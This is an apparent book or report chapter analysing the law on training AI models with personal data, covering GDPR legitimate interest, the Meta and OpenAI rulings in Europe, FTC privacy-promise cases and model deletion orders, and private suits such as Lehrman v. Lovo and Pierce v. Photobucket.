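Consent is one legal basis for using personal data under the GDPR, but a developer cannot realistically ask everyone whose name appears in a web archive. Developers often rely on legitimate interest instead, which does not require consent. It involves three tests:

- The company must have a real and lawful interest, such as improving a chatbot.
- It must need the data for that purpose. If it could do as well with less personal data, it fails this test.
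- The person's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's. This depends partly on what she could reasonably expect to happen to her data.

When a company relies on legitimate interest to use someone's personal data, that person can object at any time for reasons relating to her own situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds for continuing. It normally has a month to respond. The person does not need a copyright in the text or an account with the company, so the man whose sister blogged about his stroke could object.

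National data protection authorities coordinate through the European Data Protection Board. In December 2024, at Ireland's request, the Board issued *Opinion 28/2024* on AI models. It accepted that legitimate interest can justify training but left each authority to apply the three tests to the facts. These include whether the data was public, the privacy settings of the site it came from, and whether the person had any relationship with the developer. A company can strengthen its case for legitimate interest by waiting between collecting data and using it, or by letting people opt out without giving a reason.

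The Board also said that a developer who claims a model is anonymous must show that the chance of extracting someone's personal data from it is insignificant. It is not enough that the model consists of numbers. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, an authority can fine it, order it to delete the data or, in a serious case, order it to delete the model. But if the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, even if the training broke the law.

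For most people, then, an objection after training achieves little. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution from a trained model. The developer can remove that person's data from the next training set and filter the current chatbot's replies about them. But retraining a large model because one person objected would be expensive, and authorities must keep their orders proportionate.

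### Meta's public posts

In April 2025, Meta announced that it would start training its models on May 27 on public posts and comments by adults in the EU, and on their exchanges with its AI assistant. A consumer organization in North Rhine-Westphalia sought an urgent injunction against the use of the posts, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on May 23.

The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training and could not achieve the same result by less intrusive means. They also counted several features of the plan in Meta's favor. It covered only posts that users had made public, which search engines could also find. It excluded private messages between users, so the court did not approve training on those. Meta also planned to leave identifiers such as full names and email addresses out of the data, although names can still appear in the body of a post.

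Notice and the right to object were just as important. Meta had told users about the plan in its apps and, where possible, by email. They had several weeks to fill out an objection form or make their posts private. Meta did not require a reason for objecting, which made its opt-out broader than the GDPR's right to object.

Public posts can reveal someone's health, religion or politics, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other data. A company generally cannot use such information unless an exception applies, such as when the person has "manifestly made public" the details. That exception covered users who posted about themselves, but not the people they mentioned. For those people, the court held that the ban takes effect only when they ask Meta to remove their sensitive details.

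That step is hard to reconcile with the wording of the GDPR, which bans the use of sensitive data from the start. The court borrowed the idea from rulings on search engines, whose operators also cannot check every page in advance. But people can search for their own names and ask a search engine to delist a result, and they have no similar way to find out that a friend's post mentioning them is in a training set. The court's reasoning is also weak on old posts, because people who wrote on Facebook in 2012 could not have expected AI training and may not have received an email sent in 2025 if they had abandoned the account.

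The court decided after a quick review, as is normal for an urgent application, so other courts may reach a different result after a full trial. The ruling also offers little guidance on chatbot conversations. A developer that trains on chats cannot argue that its users had already made the text public. It has to rely more on clear notice and an easy opt-out, which are easier to provide because every user has an account.

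### The Italian fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was stricter. It blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the block a month later, after OpenAI added privacy notices and a form for objecting to training. In December 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained on personal data before identifying an adequate legal basis and had not told people enough about it. The Garante also cited the lack of age checks and a data breach that OpenAI had not reported to it. It ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media explaining how people could object.

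OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period. In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the decision, which had imposed the best-known European penalty for training a chatbot on personal data. The Garante's view of the legal basis now carries much less weight. Since OpenAI set up its European headquarters in Dublin, Ireland's authority has taken the lead on complaints about the company's current practices.

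### A proposed change to the GDPR

The European Commission wants to settle the dispute through legislation. In November 2025, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. One article would state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI. The package would also have narrowed the definition of personal data. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, data without names would not have counted as personal for a company that had no means of identifying the people in it.

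In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, had rejected the article on training. But on October 21, they agreed on a position that includes a similar article. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights, though it would no longer face the argument that AI training can never qualify as a legitimate interest. The Council kept the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

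The privacy group noyb calls the position "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). The charge goes too far if the final law keeps a workable right to object, since courts such as Cologne's already accept legitimate interest. It is more convincing for people who have no account with the developer and never receive a notice. None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and the two sides then have to agree on a text.

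### Does public availability matter more in Europe?

Public availability matters more in European copyright law than in US copyright law. Once a page is lawfully open to everyone, Article 4 lets a developer copy it for training unless the author has opted out. In the US, the developer still has to prove fair use. The source of the copy also matters more in Europe. Szpunar would not let developers rely on the exception for obviously illegal sources such as shadow libraries, whereas Judge Chhabria accepted Meta's fair use defense even though Meta had used shadow libraries.

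Even in Europe, the permission comes from the statute, not from the author's decision to publish. In *Like Company*, Google argued that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly allow chatbots to reuse them, but Szpunar rejected this argument.

Public availability matters less in European privacy law than in US privacy law. California's privacy act excludes much public information, while the GDPR still applies to a name or diagnosis on a page anyone can read. Under the GDPR, public access helps a company only when a court weighs its interests against those of the person the data describes.

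Both copyright and data protection law apply to the woman's blog post about her brother. If she does not reserve her rights, a European developer can probably copy her words without infringing her copyright. The information about his stroke is still her brother's health data, and he did not make it public himself. He can object and ask the developer to delete it, although under the Cologne court's approach he may have no protection until he finds out that the developer has the post.

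## How regulators treat broken promises about data

The United States has no general privacy statute like the GDPR, so an American regulator's case against a company over user data often starts with something the company told its customers. The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive and unfair business practices, which are separate violations with separate tests.

### Deception and unfairness

Under a policy that the FTC adopted in 1983, a company deceives consumers if three things are true:

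- It said something, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
- A consumer acting reasonably would have been misled.
- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose to do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, and it normally presumes that an express promise is material.

A practice can be unfair even if the company said nothing false. Congress wrote this test into the FTC Act in 1994:

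- The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC applied both tests in *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004). Gateway sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products. Its privacy policy promised not to "sell, rent or loan" customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and never to give anyone information about children under 13. In April 2003, it began renting customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories to marketers, along with the age range and gender of their children. In June, it rewrote the policy to allow sharing without telling customers, and kept renting data it had collected under the old policy.

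The FTC accused Gateway of deceiving customers by breaking its promises not to share their data and to notify them of material changes to its privacy policy. The agency also called it unfair to apply the new policy to data Gateway had already collected. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004), the injury was unwanted mail and telemarketing calls.

The case against Gateway rested on the fact that customers had given it their information on a stated condition, which it broke. The case did not depend on copyright or secrecy. Copyright does not cover a name or phone number, and many of the customers were presumably in the phone book. Likewise, a no-training promise covers a chat about a soup recipe as fully as one about a diagnosis. The content matters more to a claim of unfairness, because substantial injury is easier to show when the details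 are sensitive.

### Three statements about training

The easiest case for the FTC is a developer that says "we never train on your chats" and then trains on them. The statement is express and false, and people may choose a chatbot or decide what to type because of it. In a January 2024 post about companies that sell access to AI models, the FTC said that companies must keep such promises and may not break them "directly or through workarounds." A workaround might be to have one model paraphrase the chats and then train another on the paraphrases. The rule applies whether the company made the promise in its terms, an advertisement or an online marketplace.

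The wording "We may use data to improve our services" is harder to judge. It is literally true, because training does improve a chatbot, but a reasonable user might think it refers to fixing bugs. The closest precedent is the FTC's 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company. The FTC alleged that Ring let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and used recordings to train algorithms. Ring had reserved the right in its terms to use recordings to improve and develop products, but the FTC did not accept this as adequate notice or consent. Ring settled, agreeing to pay $5.8 million and delete models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully, so no court decided whether the wording was adequate. Some of the cameras were in bedrooms and bathrooms, so the FTC would probably find it harder to win a case about ordinary chats.

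If the developer says nothing about training, the outcome depends on what else it says. A company that advertises a "private" chatbot without mentioning that it trains on users' chats has told a half-truth, which can be deceptive. Complete silence is different. In a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel from their tanks, the FTC decided that the manufacturer's failure to warn farmers was unfair but not deceptive. To prove unfairness against a silent chatbot developer, the FTC would have to show substantial injury, which is difficult if a chat's only effect was to adjust a model's weights slightly.

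Deception law therefore discourages companies from making promises about training, since a developer that promises nothing takes less legal risk than one that makes a strong promise and breaks it by mistake. One reason to make the promise anyway is to compete for privacy-conscious customers.

### Everalbum, Alexa and OkCupid

Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, told users from July 2018 to April 2019 that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. According to the FTC, only users in three US states and the European Union had that choice. For everyone else, the feature was on and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also extracted millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with faces from public datasets, and used them to develop facial recognition technology, including services it sold to businesses. It had promised to delete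 the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them.

In May 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of breaking promises about Alexa, its voice assistant. Amazon had told users they could delete their voice recordings. The agencies alleged that it kept children's recordings indefinitely by default, and kept written transcripts of them even after parents asked for deletion. Children speak differently from adults, so their recordings were useful for training Alexa to understand them. Amazon denied breaking the law but settled.

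The dating service OkCupid told users that it shared personal information only with certain recipients, such as service providers and business partners, unless it told users first and let them opt out. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, the chief executive of Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested, asked one of those founders for large sets of user photos in September 2014. OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photos, along with demographic and location data. Clarifai paid nothing and signed no agreement limiting what it could do with them. OkCupid later denied to users that it had released their information to Clarifai.

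OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas settled in March 2026. The remedies in these cases and Gateway's varied widely.

| Case | Money | Data | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway (2004) | $4,608, its profit from the rentals | No sharing of older data without opt-in consent | None involved |
| Everalbum (2021) | None | Delete former users' photos and videos, and face data derived without consent | Delete those developed with users' photos |
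| Amazon Alexa (2023) | $25 million | Delete inactive child accounts and some voice and location data | No further training on data it had to delete |
| OkCupid (2026) | None | No deletion among the announced terms | No deletion among the announced terms |

The amounts companies had to pay differ partly because the FTC's powers are limited. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but a children's privacy law allowed the penalty against Amazon. The FTC sued OkCupid under a provision that does not let the agency recover money for consumers, as the Supreme Court held in 2021.

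That does not explain why OkCupid's settlement was so weak in other respects. The FTC announced only a permanent ban on misrepresenting how the companies handle personal data and what their privacy controls do. The ban adds little to existing law except the threat of punishment for contempt of court. Global Dating Insights' *FTC Settles with Match Group Over OkCupid User Data Sharing* (2026) also notes that there was no fine. Clarifai was not a defendant, so the settlement does not require it to delete anything and makes no practical difference to users whose photos ended up in an AI company's dataset.

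### How a model deletion order works

A model deletion order requires a company to destroy improperly obtained data and the models it built from that data. The FTC (2021) finalized such an order against Everalbum that May. The company had to delete the photos of users who had left, along with any face embeddings (sets of numbers that describe a face) it had derived from the photos of users who had not expressly consented. It also had to delete every facial recognition model or algorithm it had developed with users' photos or videos.

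Without the last step, Everalbum could have deleted the photos and kept selling the technology it had built with them. Commissioner Rohit Chopra, whose statement the World Privacy Forum quotes, wrote that the order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception." He added that commissioners had previously let companies that broke data protection law keep such technology.

The FTC ordered Everalbum to delete its models even though the company had trained them on public datasets as well as its users' faces. The agency's January 2024 post describes such orders as covering products developed "in whole or in part" with unlawfully obtained data. The listed terms did not require Everalbum to delete the public images.

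Applying that standard to a large general model would be much harder. Suppose a developer promises not to train on chats, but a software error puts 100,000 of them into a training set of 10 trillion tokens. Taken literally, "in part" would require the developer to destroy the whole model. Retraining could be expensive, and businesses that built products on the model would suffer for a mistake they didn't make. The chats may have had almost no effect on the model's abilities, so the developer could lose far more than it gained. The FTC has obtained these orders largely through settlements, so courts have had little chance to decide whether such a result would be proportionate.

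A narrower order might work if the chats were added late in training. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and the FTC could require them to return to a copy from before the chats were added and retrain from there. This would not help if the chats were mixed in from the start. It is also unclear whether an order would cover a second model trained on text generated by the first. If the developer had released the weights for download, it could not delete the copies that others had downloaded.

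For these reasons, the Alexa remedy is probably a better guide to what a leading developer would face. The developer would have to delete the chats and stop using them, but could keep the existing model. The threat of a full deletion order could still influence settlement talks, particularly if the developer had broken its promise deliberately and the chats had made the model noticeably better.

### Changing the terms for data already collected

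A company can usually change its terms for data it hasn't yet collected if it gives adequate notice. A retroactive change is different because people shared the data under a stricter promise. The FTC called *Gateway* its first case about a material change to a privacy policy.

In its old policy, Gateway had warned that its practices might change and said customers could then opt out by email. The FTC's order instead barred Gateway from sharing data it had collected before June 20, 2003 unless the customer expressly opted in, and applied the same rule to any later material change. The order was to last 20 years and bound only Gateway. When Visa raised concerns about the opt-in rule, the FTC (2004) replied that the order did not interpret the separate federal law on financial privacy.

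In February 2024, the FTC applied the same reasoning to AI. It warned that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. It also pointed out that users attracted by a privacy promise may find it hard to switch services later, which makes the injury harder to avoid.

Anthropic changed its policy more openly in August 2025. Until then, the company had said it would not train on consumer chats unless a user opted in, sent feedback about a chat, or had one flagged for safety review. On August 28, it announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it. The change did not apply to business accounts or the API. Existing users saw a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller switch for training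 that was already on. To keep using Claude, they had to choose by September 28, a deadline Anthropic later extended to October 8. They could turn training off later, but this would not remove their chats from models already trained.

Anthropic applied the change only to new chats and to old ones that a user resumed. This avoids most of the problem in *Gateway*, because Anthropic told users directly and did not claim a right to everything they had written before.

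Training on resumed chats is harder to justify. Suppose the woman from the earlier examples typed the paragraph about her brother's stroke in June 2025, left the switch on in September, and returned to the same chat in November to ask for a shorter version. The new terms cover her November message, but if Anthropic trains on the whole conversation, it also applies them to a paragraph she wrote under the old promise.

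Whether that is lawful depends mainly on what counts as consent. In its January 2024 post, the FTC said a company that uses data for a new purpose should give clear notice and obtain "affirmative express consent." Clicking "Accept" is an affirmative act, but a weak sign of agreement to training when the switch was already on and some users probably never noticed it. Anthropic could reply that the pop-up disclosed the change and that anyone worried about an old chat could turn training off or start a new chat. This is a good answer to an unfairness claim, because it means users could avoid the injury. It would be more persuasive if the switch had been off by default or Claude warned users before they resumed an old chat. The FTC has not publicly accused Anthropic of breaking the law over the change.

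### Do the 2024 warnings still stand?

The FTC published both 2024 posts under its previous chair, Lina Khan. In March 2025, under her successor, Andrew Ferguson, it deleted more than 300 posts from its website, according to Gizmodo. Common Dreams, citing *Wired*, reports that the deletions included consumer protection guidance on AI. The two posts about training promises and quiet changes to terms were apparently still online in mid-2026.

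The staff posts' legal weight does not depend much on whether they stay there. They never had the force of law, and the statute they interpreted has not changed. The FTC's current leadership also brought the OkCupid case, and the head of its consumer protection bureau said then that the FTC "enforces the privacy promises that companies make." A developer that breaks a clear no-training promise should therefore still expect trouble from the FTC. How the current FTC would treat a retroactive policy change is less certain, because the OkCupid case alleged a plain breach of an existing policy.

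### The 2026 investigations and state suits

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each ran to more than 50 pages and mainly concerned security incidents and safeguards, but also asked for marketing materials and documents about privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26 (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

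The FTC could use a company's privacy policies and marketing to check whether the company's conduct matched its promises. But it has not publicly alleged that either company broke a promise about training data, and the request for documents does not show that it suspects either of doing so.

The eight state suits against OpenAI, filed on the same day as the FTC's demands, are mainly about promises of safety, but Montana's includes a claim under its state privacy law, Bernard and Hendrix report. The states also want OpenAI to delete user data, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has sued separately over harmful advice and features allegedly addictive to children.

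### Has the FTC treated scraping the same way?

The FTC has not brought a comparable case against an AI developer for training on scraped public works. It came closest in 2023, when it told the US Copyright Office in a comment that training on protected expression without the creator's consent may also be unfair or deceptive, especially if it misleads consumers or reduces the value of the creator's work. The comment does not bind the courts.

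An older case suggests how the FTC might approach scraping. In 2014, it sued the operators of Jerk.com, a website that labeled people "Jerk" or "not a Jerk." The site had profiles of millions of people, many of them children, with most names and photos taken from Facebook. The FTC accused the operators of deception, rather than of copying the profiles, because they falsely claimed that the site's users had written them and sold memberships with benefits that buyers did not receive. A federal appeals court upheld the finding of deception in 2016.

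A blogger whose posts end up in a training set usually can't point to a similar false statement, because the developer never promised her anything, so the FTC would have to argue that the training was unfair. She might struggle to avoid the copying, but the FTC would also need to show that it caused her substantial injury that the model's benefits did not outweigh. Her position would improve if the developer had falsely claimed to obey robots.txt, as Reddit alleges Anthropic did, because the FTC could treat that claim as deceptive.

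## What a promise adds in a private lawsuit

FTC settlements often pay nothing to the people a company misled, as in the OkCupid case. A user who wants compensation can try suing on the promise herself. Suppose a chatbot's terms say "We do not train on your conversations," the woman from the earlier examples types her paragraph about her brother's stroke, and the developer trains on it anyway. She would have to establish five things:

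1. The developer made the statement.
2. The statement was legally binding.
3. It covered training.
4. The developer broke it.
5. The breach caused her a loss that the law recognizes.

A blogger whose posts a crawler copied usually fails at the first step. A chatbot user can often get through the first three steps, but the last two are much harder. Two voice actors have tested most of the argument in court.

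### Lehrman v. Lovo

Lovo sold software that reads text aloud in synthetic voices. In 2019 and 2020, its staff hired the New York voice actors Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, using screen names that did not reveal the company. When Sage asked what her recordings were for, the client said they were "test scripts for radio ads" and would stay inside the company. Lehrman's client said his were for internal academic research and assured him that it would not use the scripts for anything else. Sage received $400 and Lehrman $1,200.

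In July 2023, the actors heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. They allege that Lovo cloned both their voices, sold them to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman," and used the recordings to train its AI model, Genny. Lovo said it had permission.

In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), Judge Oetken ruled on the company's motion to dismiss, a stage at which a court assumes the alleged facts are true.

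| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The messages set out the deal, including the limits on use |
| Copyright: playing Sage's recording to investors | Survived | Lovo had not bought promotional rights |
| Copyright: training | Dismissed, but the actors could amend | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright: the cloned voices | Dismissed | Copyright protects a recording, not the sound of a voice |
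| New York's ban on commercial use of a person's voice without written consent | Survived | The ban covers digital clones |
| New York consumer law | Survived | Lovo allegedly misled its subscribers about their rights to use the voices |
| Fraud | Dismissed | No recoverable loss, and the claim repeated the contract claim |
| Unjust enrichment and conversion (taking another's property) | Dismissed | The state's voice statute displaces them |
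| Federal trademark and false advertising | Dismissed | The voices did not function as trademarks, and the ads were not false in the way the statute requires |

Lovo objected to the contract claim mainly on the basis of New York's statute of frauds, which requires a signed writing for agreements that nobody can complete within a year. Oetken agreed that the rule applied, because the limits on use had no end date, but he held that chat messages can be a writing and a screen name can be a signature. A promise never to train on someone's data has no end date either, so in New York a salesperson's spoken assurance might be unenforceable where a published term would not be.

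Lovo also argued that Fiverr's standard terms gave it a license to train. Those terms let the buyer of a basic voice recording use it for any purpose except commercials. Oetken found it plausible that the private messages had overridden this license. Sage's messages did not mention AI, but Oetken thought it self-evident that making test scripts for radio ads does not include building a commercial AI model.

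The copyright claim over training failed because the actors had said only that Lovo used their voices "to train Genny," so Oetken could not tell which of their exclusive rights Lovo might have infringed. The actors filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, according to the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World. MLex's *Lovo moves to dismiss amended US infringement claims from voice actors* (2025) reports that Lovo said the new complaint still did not describe any copying of actual sounds.

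Oetken never ruled on that reply. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) stated that the company had filed for liquidation on May 27, and he paused the case the next day, less than three weeks before the hearing. The company listed assets of $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The actors had hoped to represent everyone whose voice Lovo used without permission, so even a complete victory might bring each person very little money.

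### Is the statement binding?

A developer may argue that a sentence on a help page is marketing and not part of the contract. Courts ask whether the reader could fairly take it as a commitment. "We do not train on your conversations" commits the company to something definite, unlike "We value your privacy." Lovo's promises came from anonymous accounts in informal chats, and Judge Oetken still let the actors rely on them. The user's position is weaker if the main terms include a clause making them the entire agreement, since that may exclude the help page.

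A contract needs an exchange. A free user lets the developer process her text and may help it attract paying customers, which could answer the further argument the developer might make, that she gave nothing in return. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, Judge Hochberg (2008) made a similar point about free software, which can bring its creators reputation and improvements even if nobody pays for it.

A more serious problem is that most terms let the developer change them. The developer can then argue that its promise lasted only until the next version of the terms.

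*Pierce v. Photobucket* tested a version of this argument. Photobucket, a photo storage site, lost most of its users after it raised prices in 2017 but kept their pictures. In 2024, it emailed them to ask whether to keep or delete their accounts. Anyone who clicked a link, even to delete an account, was shown new terms that let the company extract biometric data from the photos for AI. Users who did not opt out within 45 days supposedly agreed to the terms.

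Former users sued Photobucket, alleging that it had illegally used more than 13 billion stored photos to train AI. The company says it has not pursued the AI plan, but according to Courthouse News, the complaint cites emails warning one plaintiff, Pierce, that buyers may already have his photos for AI training.

In March 2026, Judge Philip Brimmer in Colorado decided which plaintiffs had accepted the 2024 terms. Pierce had last logged in ten years earlier, under terms that treated "continued use" as acceptance of any changes. Brimmer held that leaving photos on a site is not continued use, and he ruled the same way for another plaintiff who had been away since 2013. But he held that Niki Hughes was bound by the 2024 terms, although she had last logged in no later than 2011. According to Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026), he reasoned that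 her original terms had given her notice that Photobucket could impose new ones.

Goldman, in *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*, sees no persuasive difference between Hughes and Pierce, because Pierce's terms also told him to check for changes. His criticism seems right, since hardly anyone rereads the terms of a website they abandoned 13 years ago.

The reasoning about Pierce would help someone who stopped using a chatbot and left her old chats on its servers. It would help her less if she had kept using the chatbot after clear notice of new terms.

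A fourth plaintiff, Mr. Hughes, had no account, but Niki Hughes had uploaded photos of him. Brimmer held that he could not claim rights under the terms and that their arbitration clause did not bind him. The man who had the stroke is in a similar position. He probably could not sue on a promise the developer made to his sister, but her agreement to arbitrate her claims would not take away his own privacy claims.

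### Coverage, breach and loss

A binding promise may still leave room for training. If the developer promised not to train on "personal data," it can argue that the promise doesn't cover de-identified chats, which have had names and other identifying details removed. It may also have reserved the right to train on chats that users rate or that its safety systems flag. Courts generally read ambiguous standard terms against the company that wrote them, which helps the user if "personal data" is vague but not if the terms contain a clear exception.

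Proving a breach is harder for her than it was for the voice actors. Anyone could compare the voice of "Kyle Snow" with Lehrman's, but a paragraph in a training set may leave no visible trace. A plausible complaint can get her to discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, but a suspicion based only on new terms may not be enough.

Even if the developer admits the breach, it can argue that the user lost nothing. In 2005, a federal court in New York dismissed a contract claim against the airline JetBlue, which had given passengers' data to a defense contractor despite its privacy policy. The passengers had suffered no economic loss, and New York contract law did not compensate them for the loss of privacy itself. In the Photobucket case, Judge Brimmer held that the plaintiffs could seek court orders but not damages.

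She has three possible replies:

- She paid for a private service and received a less private one, so she overpaid. This works best for a subscriber who chose the product for its privacy.
- The developer should give up what it gained. In 2020, the federal appeals court for California held that Facebook users could seek profits that the company had allegedly made by tracking them after they logged out, even if they had lost no money. But it rejected their contract claim.
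- Many states allow nominal damages, often a dollar, for a breach that caused no measurable loss. That may establish that the developer was wrong, but it will not pay a lawyer.

None of these makes a single non-paying user's case worth much. Proving loss is probably the weakest step in her argument, which is why lawyers look for statutes that set fixed damages.

### Reliance and consumer law

If the statement was not part of a contract, the user may still be able to sue over a broken promise under the doctrine of promissory estoppel. She must generally show that the promise was clear, that she relied on it reasonably and foreseeably, and that she was harmed as a result. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman alleged that a Yahoo executive promised her by phone to have fake profiles of her taken down, and that the company then did nothing for two months. A federal appeals court held that the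 law protecting websites from liability for their users' posts did not bar this kind of claim.

The same theory could cover a support email that gives an assurance about training. But the user must have relied on the assurance, so someone who never read it cannot claim that it persuaded her to type anything. A contract claim is easier to bring on this point, because standard terms generally bind both sides whether or not the customer read them.

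State consumer law can also reach statements outside the contract. In *Lovo*, Judge Oetken did not let the actors use New York's consumer statutes to challenge what the company had told them, because they were selling recordings in a private deal. They could proceed only on Lovo's promise to its subscribers that they would have full commercial rights to the voices. The actors alleged that this promise made the clones look safe to buy and so took work away from them. A chatbot developer's no-training promise fits these statutes better than Lovo's statements to the actors did, because the developer makes it to the public.

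Proving loss remains a problem. California's unfair competition statute, for example, lets individuals sue only if they have lost money or property. Subscribers can point to the price they paid. According to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*, a federal magistrate judge in California let part of a suit over Anthropic's advertising go ahead. The judge found it plausible that the company had misled buyers of its expensive plans about how much they could use Claude. That case does not concern training, but a subscriber could similarly argue that she paid for privacy she did not get.

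### When a broken promise is also copyright infringement

If training goes beyond the license that a user granted the developer, she can claim copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. The remedies differ, as Google's *Contract and Copyright Remedies Available under Open Source Licenses* explains. Contract damages aim to put the user where she would have been if the developer had kept its word, and are rarely punitive. Copyright law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, as well as injunctions and attorney's fees. For most chats, though, statutory damages are unavailable because the user did not register her text in time.

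Breaking a license term can lead to infringement if the term is a condition, but not if it is a covenant. A condition limits the license itself, so copying that violates it is unlicensed. A covenant is a separate promise. If the licensee breaks it, the license continues and the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* concerned DecoderPro, free software for programming the chips in model trains. Its license let anyone copy and modify the files "provided that" they marked their changes and met other requirements. A commercial competitor allegedly used parts of the files without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of its changes. The trial judge thought this could be only a breach of contract.

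The Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. Writing for the court, Hochberg noted that "provided that" usually introduces a condition under California law. She also found that the terms served an economic purpose because the notices led new users and programmers back to the project. Damages for a missing notice would be speculative, so the terms might have little effect without an injunction.

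*MDY v. Blizzard* reached the opposite result in 2010. Blizzard's terms for the online game *World of Warcraft* banned bots, and MDY sold Glider, a program that played the early levels automatically. Blizzard argued that players who used Glider infringed its copyright. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that the ban was a covenant. Under the court's test, quoted in Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011), a licensee infringes only by exceeding the license in a way that involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Glider neither copied nor altered the game, so the ban had no "nexus," or connection, to copyright.

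In *Notice and remedies in copyright licensing*, Ard finds this reasoning unclear because a computer copies the game into memory whenever someone plays it. If those copies count, a rule about how to play could also have the required connection.

Training on a chat satisfies the second part of the *MDY* test because the developer has to reproduce the text. Breaking a promise to delete chats after 30 days might not, because keeping an old file does not in itself make a new copy.

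The first part depends on the wording. If the terms say the developer may use chats "provided that" it does not train on them, they limit the license. If they grant a broad license to "improve our services" and a separate page says "we do not train on your chats," the statement looks more like a covenant. The user could respond that the specific promise narrows the general license, as the actors argued in *Lovo*.

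In *Jacobsen* and *MDY*, the copyright owners chose the license terms, so they could protect themselves. With a chatbot, the developer writes the license that users grant to it, so it has a strong incentive to phrase its promise as a covenant. Courts can reduce this advantage by reading unclear terms against the developer.

Fair use might still defeat her infringement claim, though breaking a promise could count slightly against the developer if courts follow the footnote about good faith in *ROSS*.

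The *Lovo* ruling would also help users who learn years later that a developer trained on their work. The actors registered their recordings only after suing, but Oetken let them add copyright claims because their original complaint had contained none. He also held that the three-year limit for those claims began when the actors discovered, or should have discovered, the infringement.

### When copyright law displaces the promise

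A developer may argue that a promise not to train is just a promise not to copy, so copyright law displaces the contract claim. The Copyright Act displaces state claims that cover the same kind of material as copyright and protect equivalent rights. Replying that her text contains uncopyrighted facts would not be enough for the user to defeat this argument, because many courts treat facts in a written work as the kind of material copyright covers.

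Her better answer is that a contract creates a different kind of right. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a license for a database of phone listings even though it assumed copyright did not protect them. The court reasoned that copyright restricts everyone, while a contract generally restricts only the people who made it.

Other courts do not always accept that distinction. In 2022, the federal appeals court for New York rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying song lyrics. Genius did not own the songs, and the court held that its contract claim was essentially about unauthorized copying.

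X's terms failed for related reasons in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, where X tried to control public posts that belonged to its users. The woman with the chatbot owns her paragraph, and her claim affects only the developer that made the promise. Her claim does not stop the public from copying anything, because the chat was never public. Alsup's ruling against X also did not rule out claims that protect users' privacy.

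In *Lovo*, Oetken held that copyright does not displace New York's voice statute, which protects a person's identity. But he wrote in a footnote that it would displace a consumer claim based on false statements about a copyright license. This suggests that a user would do better to plead that the company misled her about who would use her private information and how, not merely that it copied her words without permission. Copyright is probably less likely to displace her claim than a website's claim against a scraper, but courts have not settled the question for AI training.

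### Figma and the arbitration clause

A contract that contains a helpful promise may also include an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. Raza Khan, a startup founder, faced such a clause when he sued the design software company Figma in November 2025.

Bloomberg Law's *Figma Trained AI on User Data Without Consent, Class Action Says* (2025) reports that Khan accused Figma of training AI models on its customers' designs without asking, despite repeated promises not to use their data for its own purposes. He also wanted to represent other subscribers. Figma said it does not train on customer data without explicit authorization, according to LexisNexis' *Figma sued for allegedly misusing customer data for AI training*.

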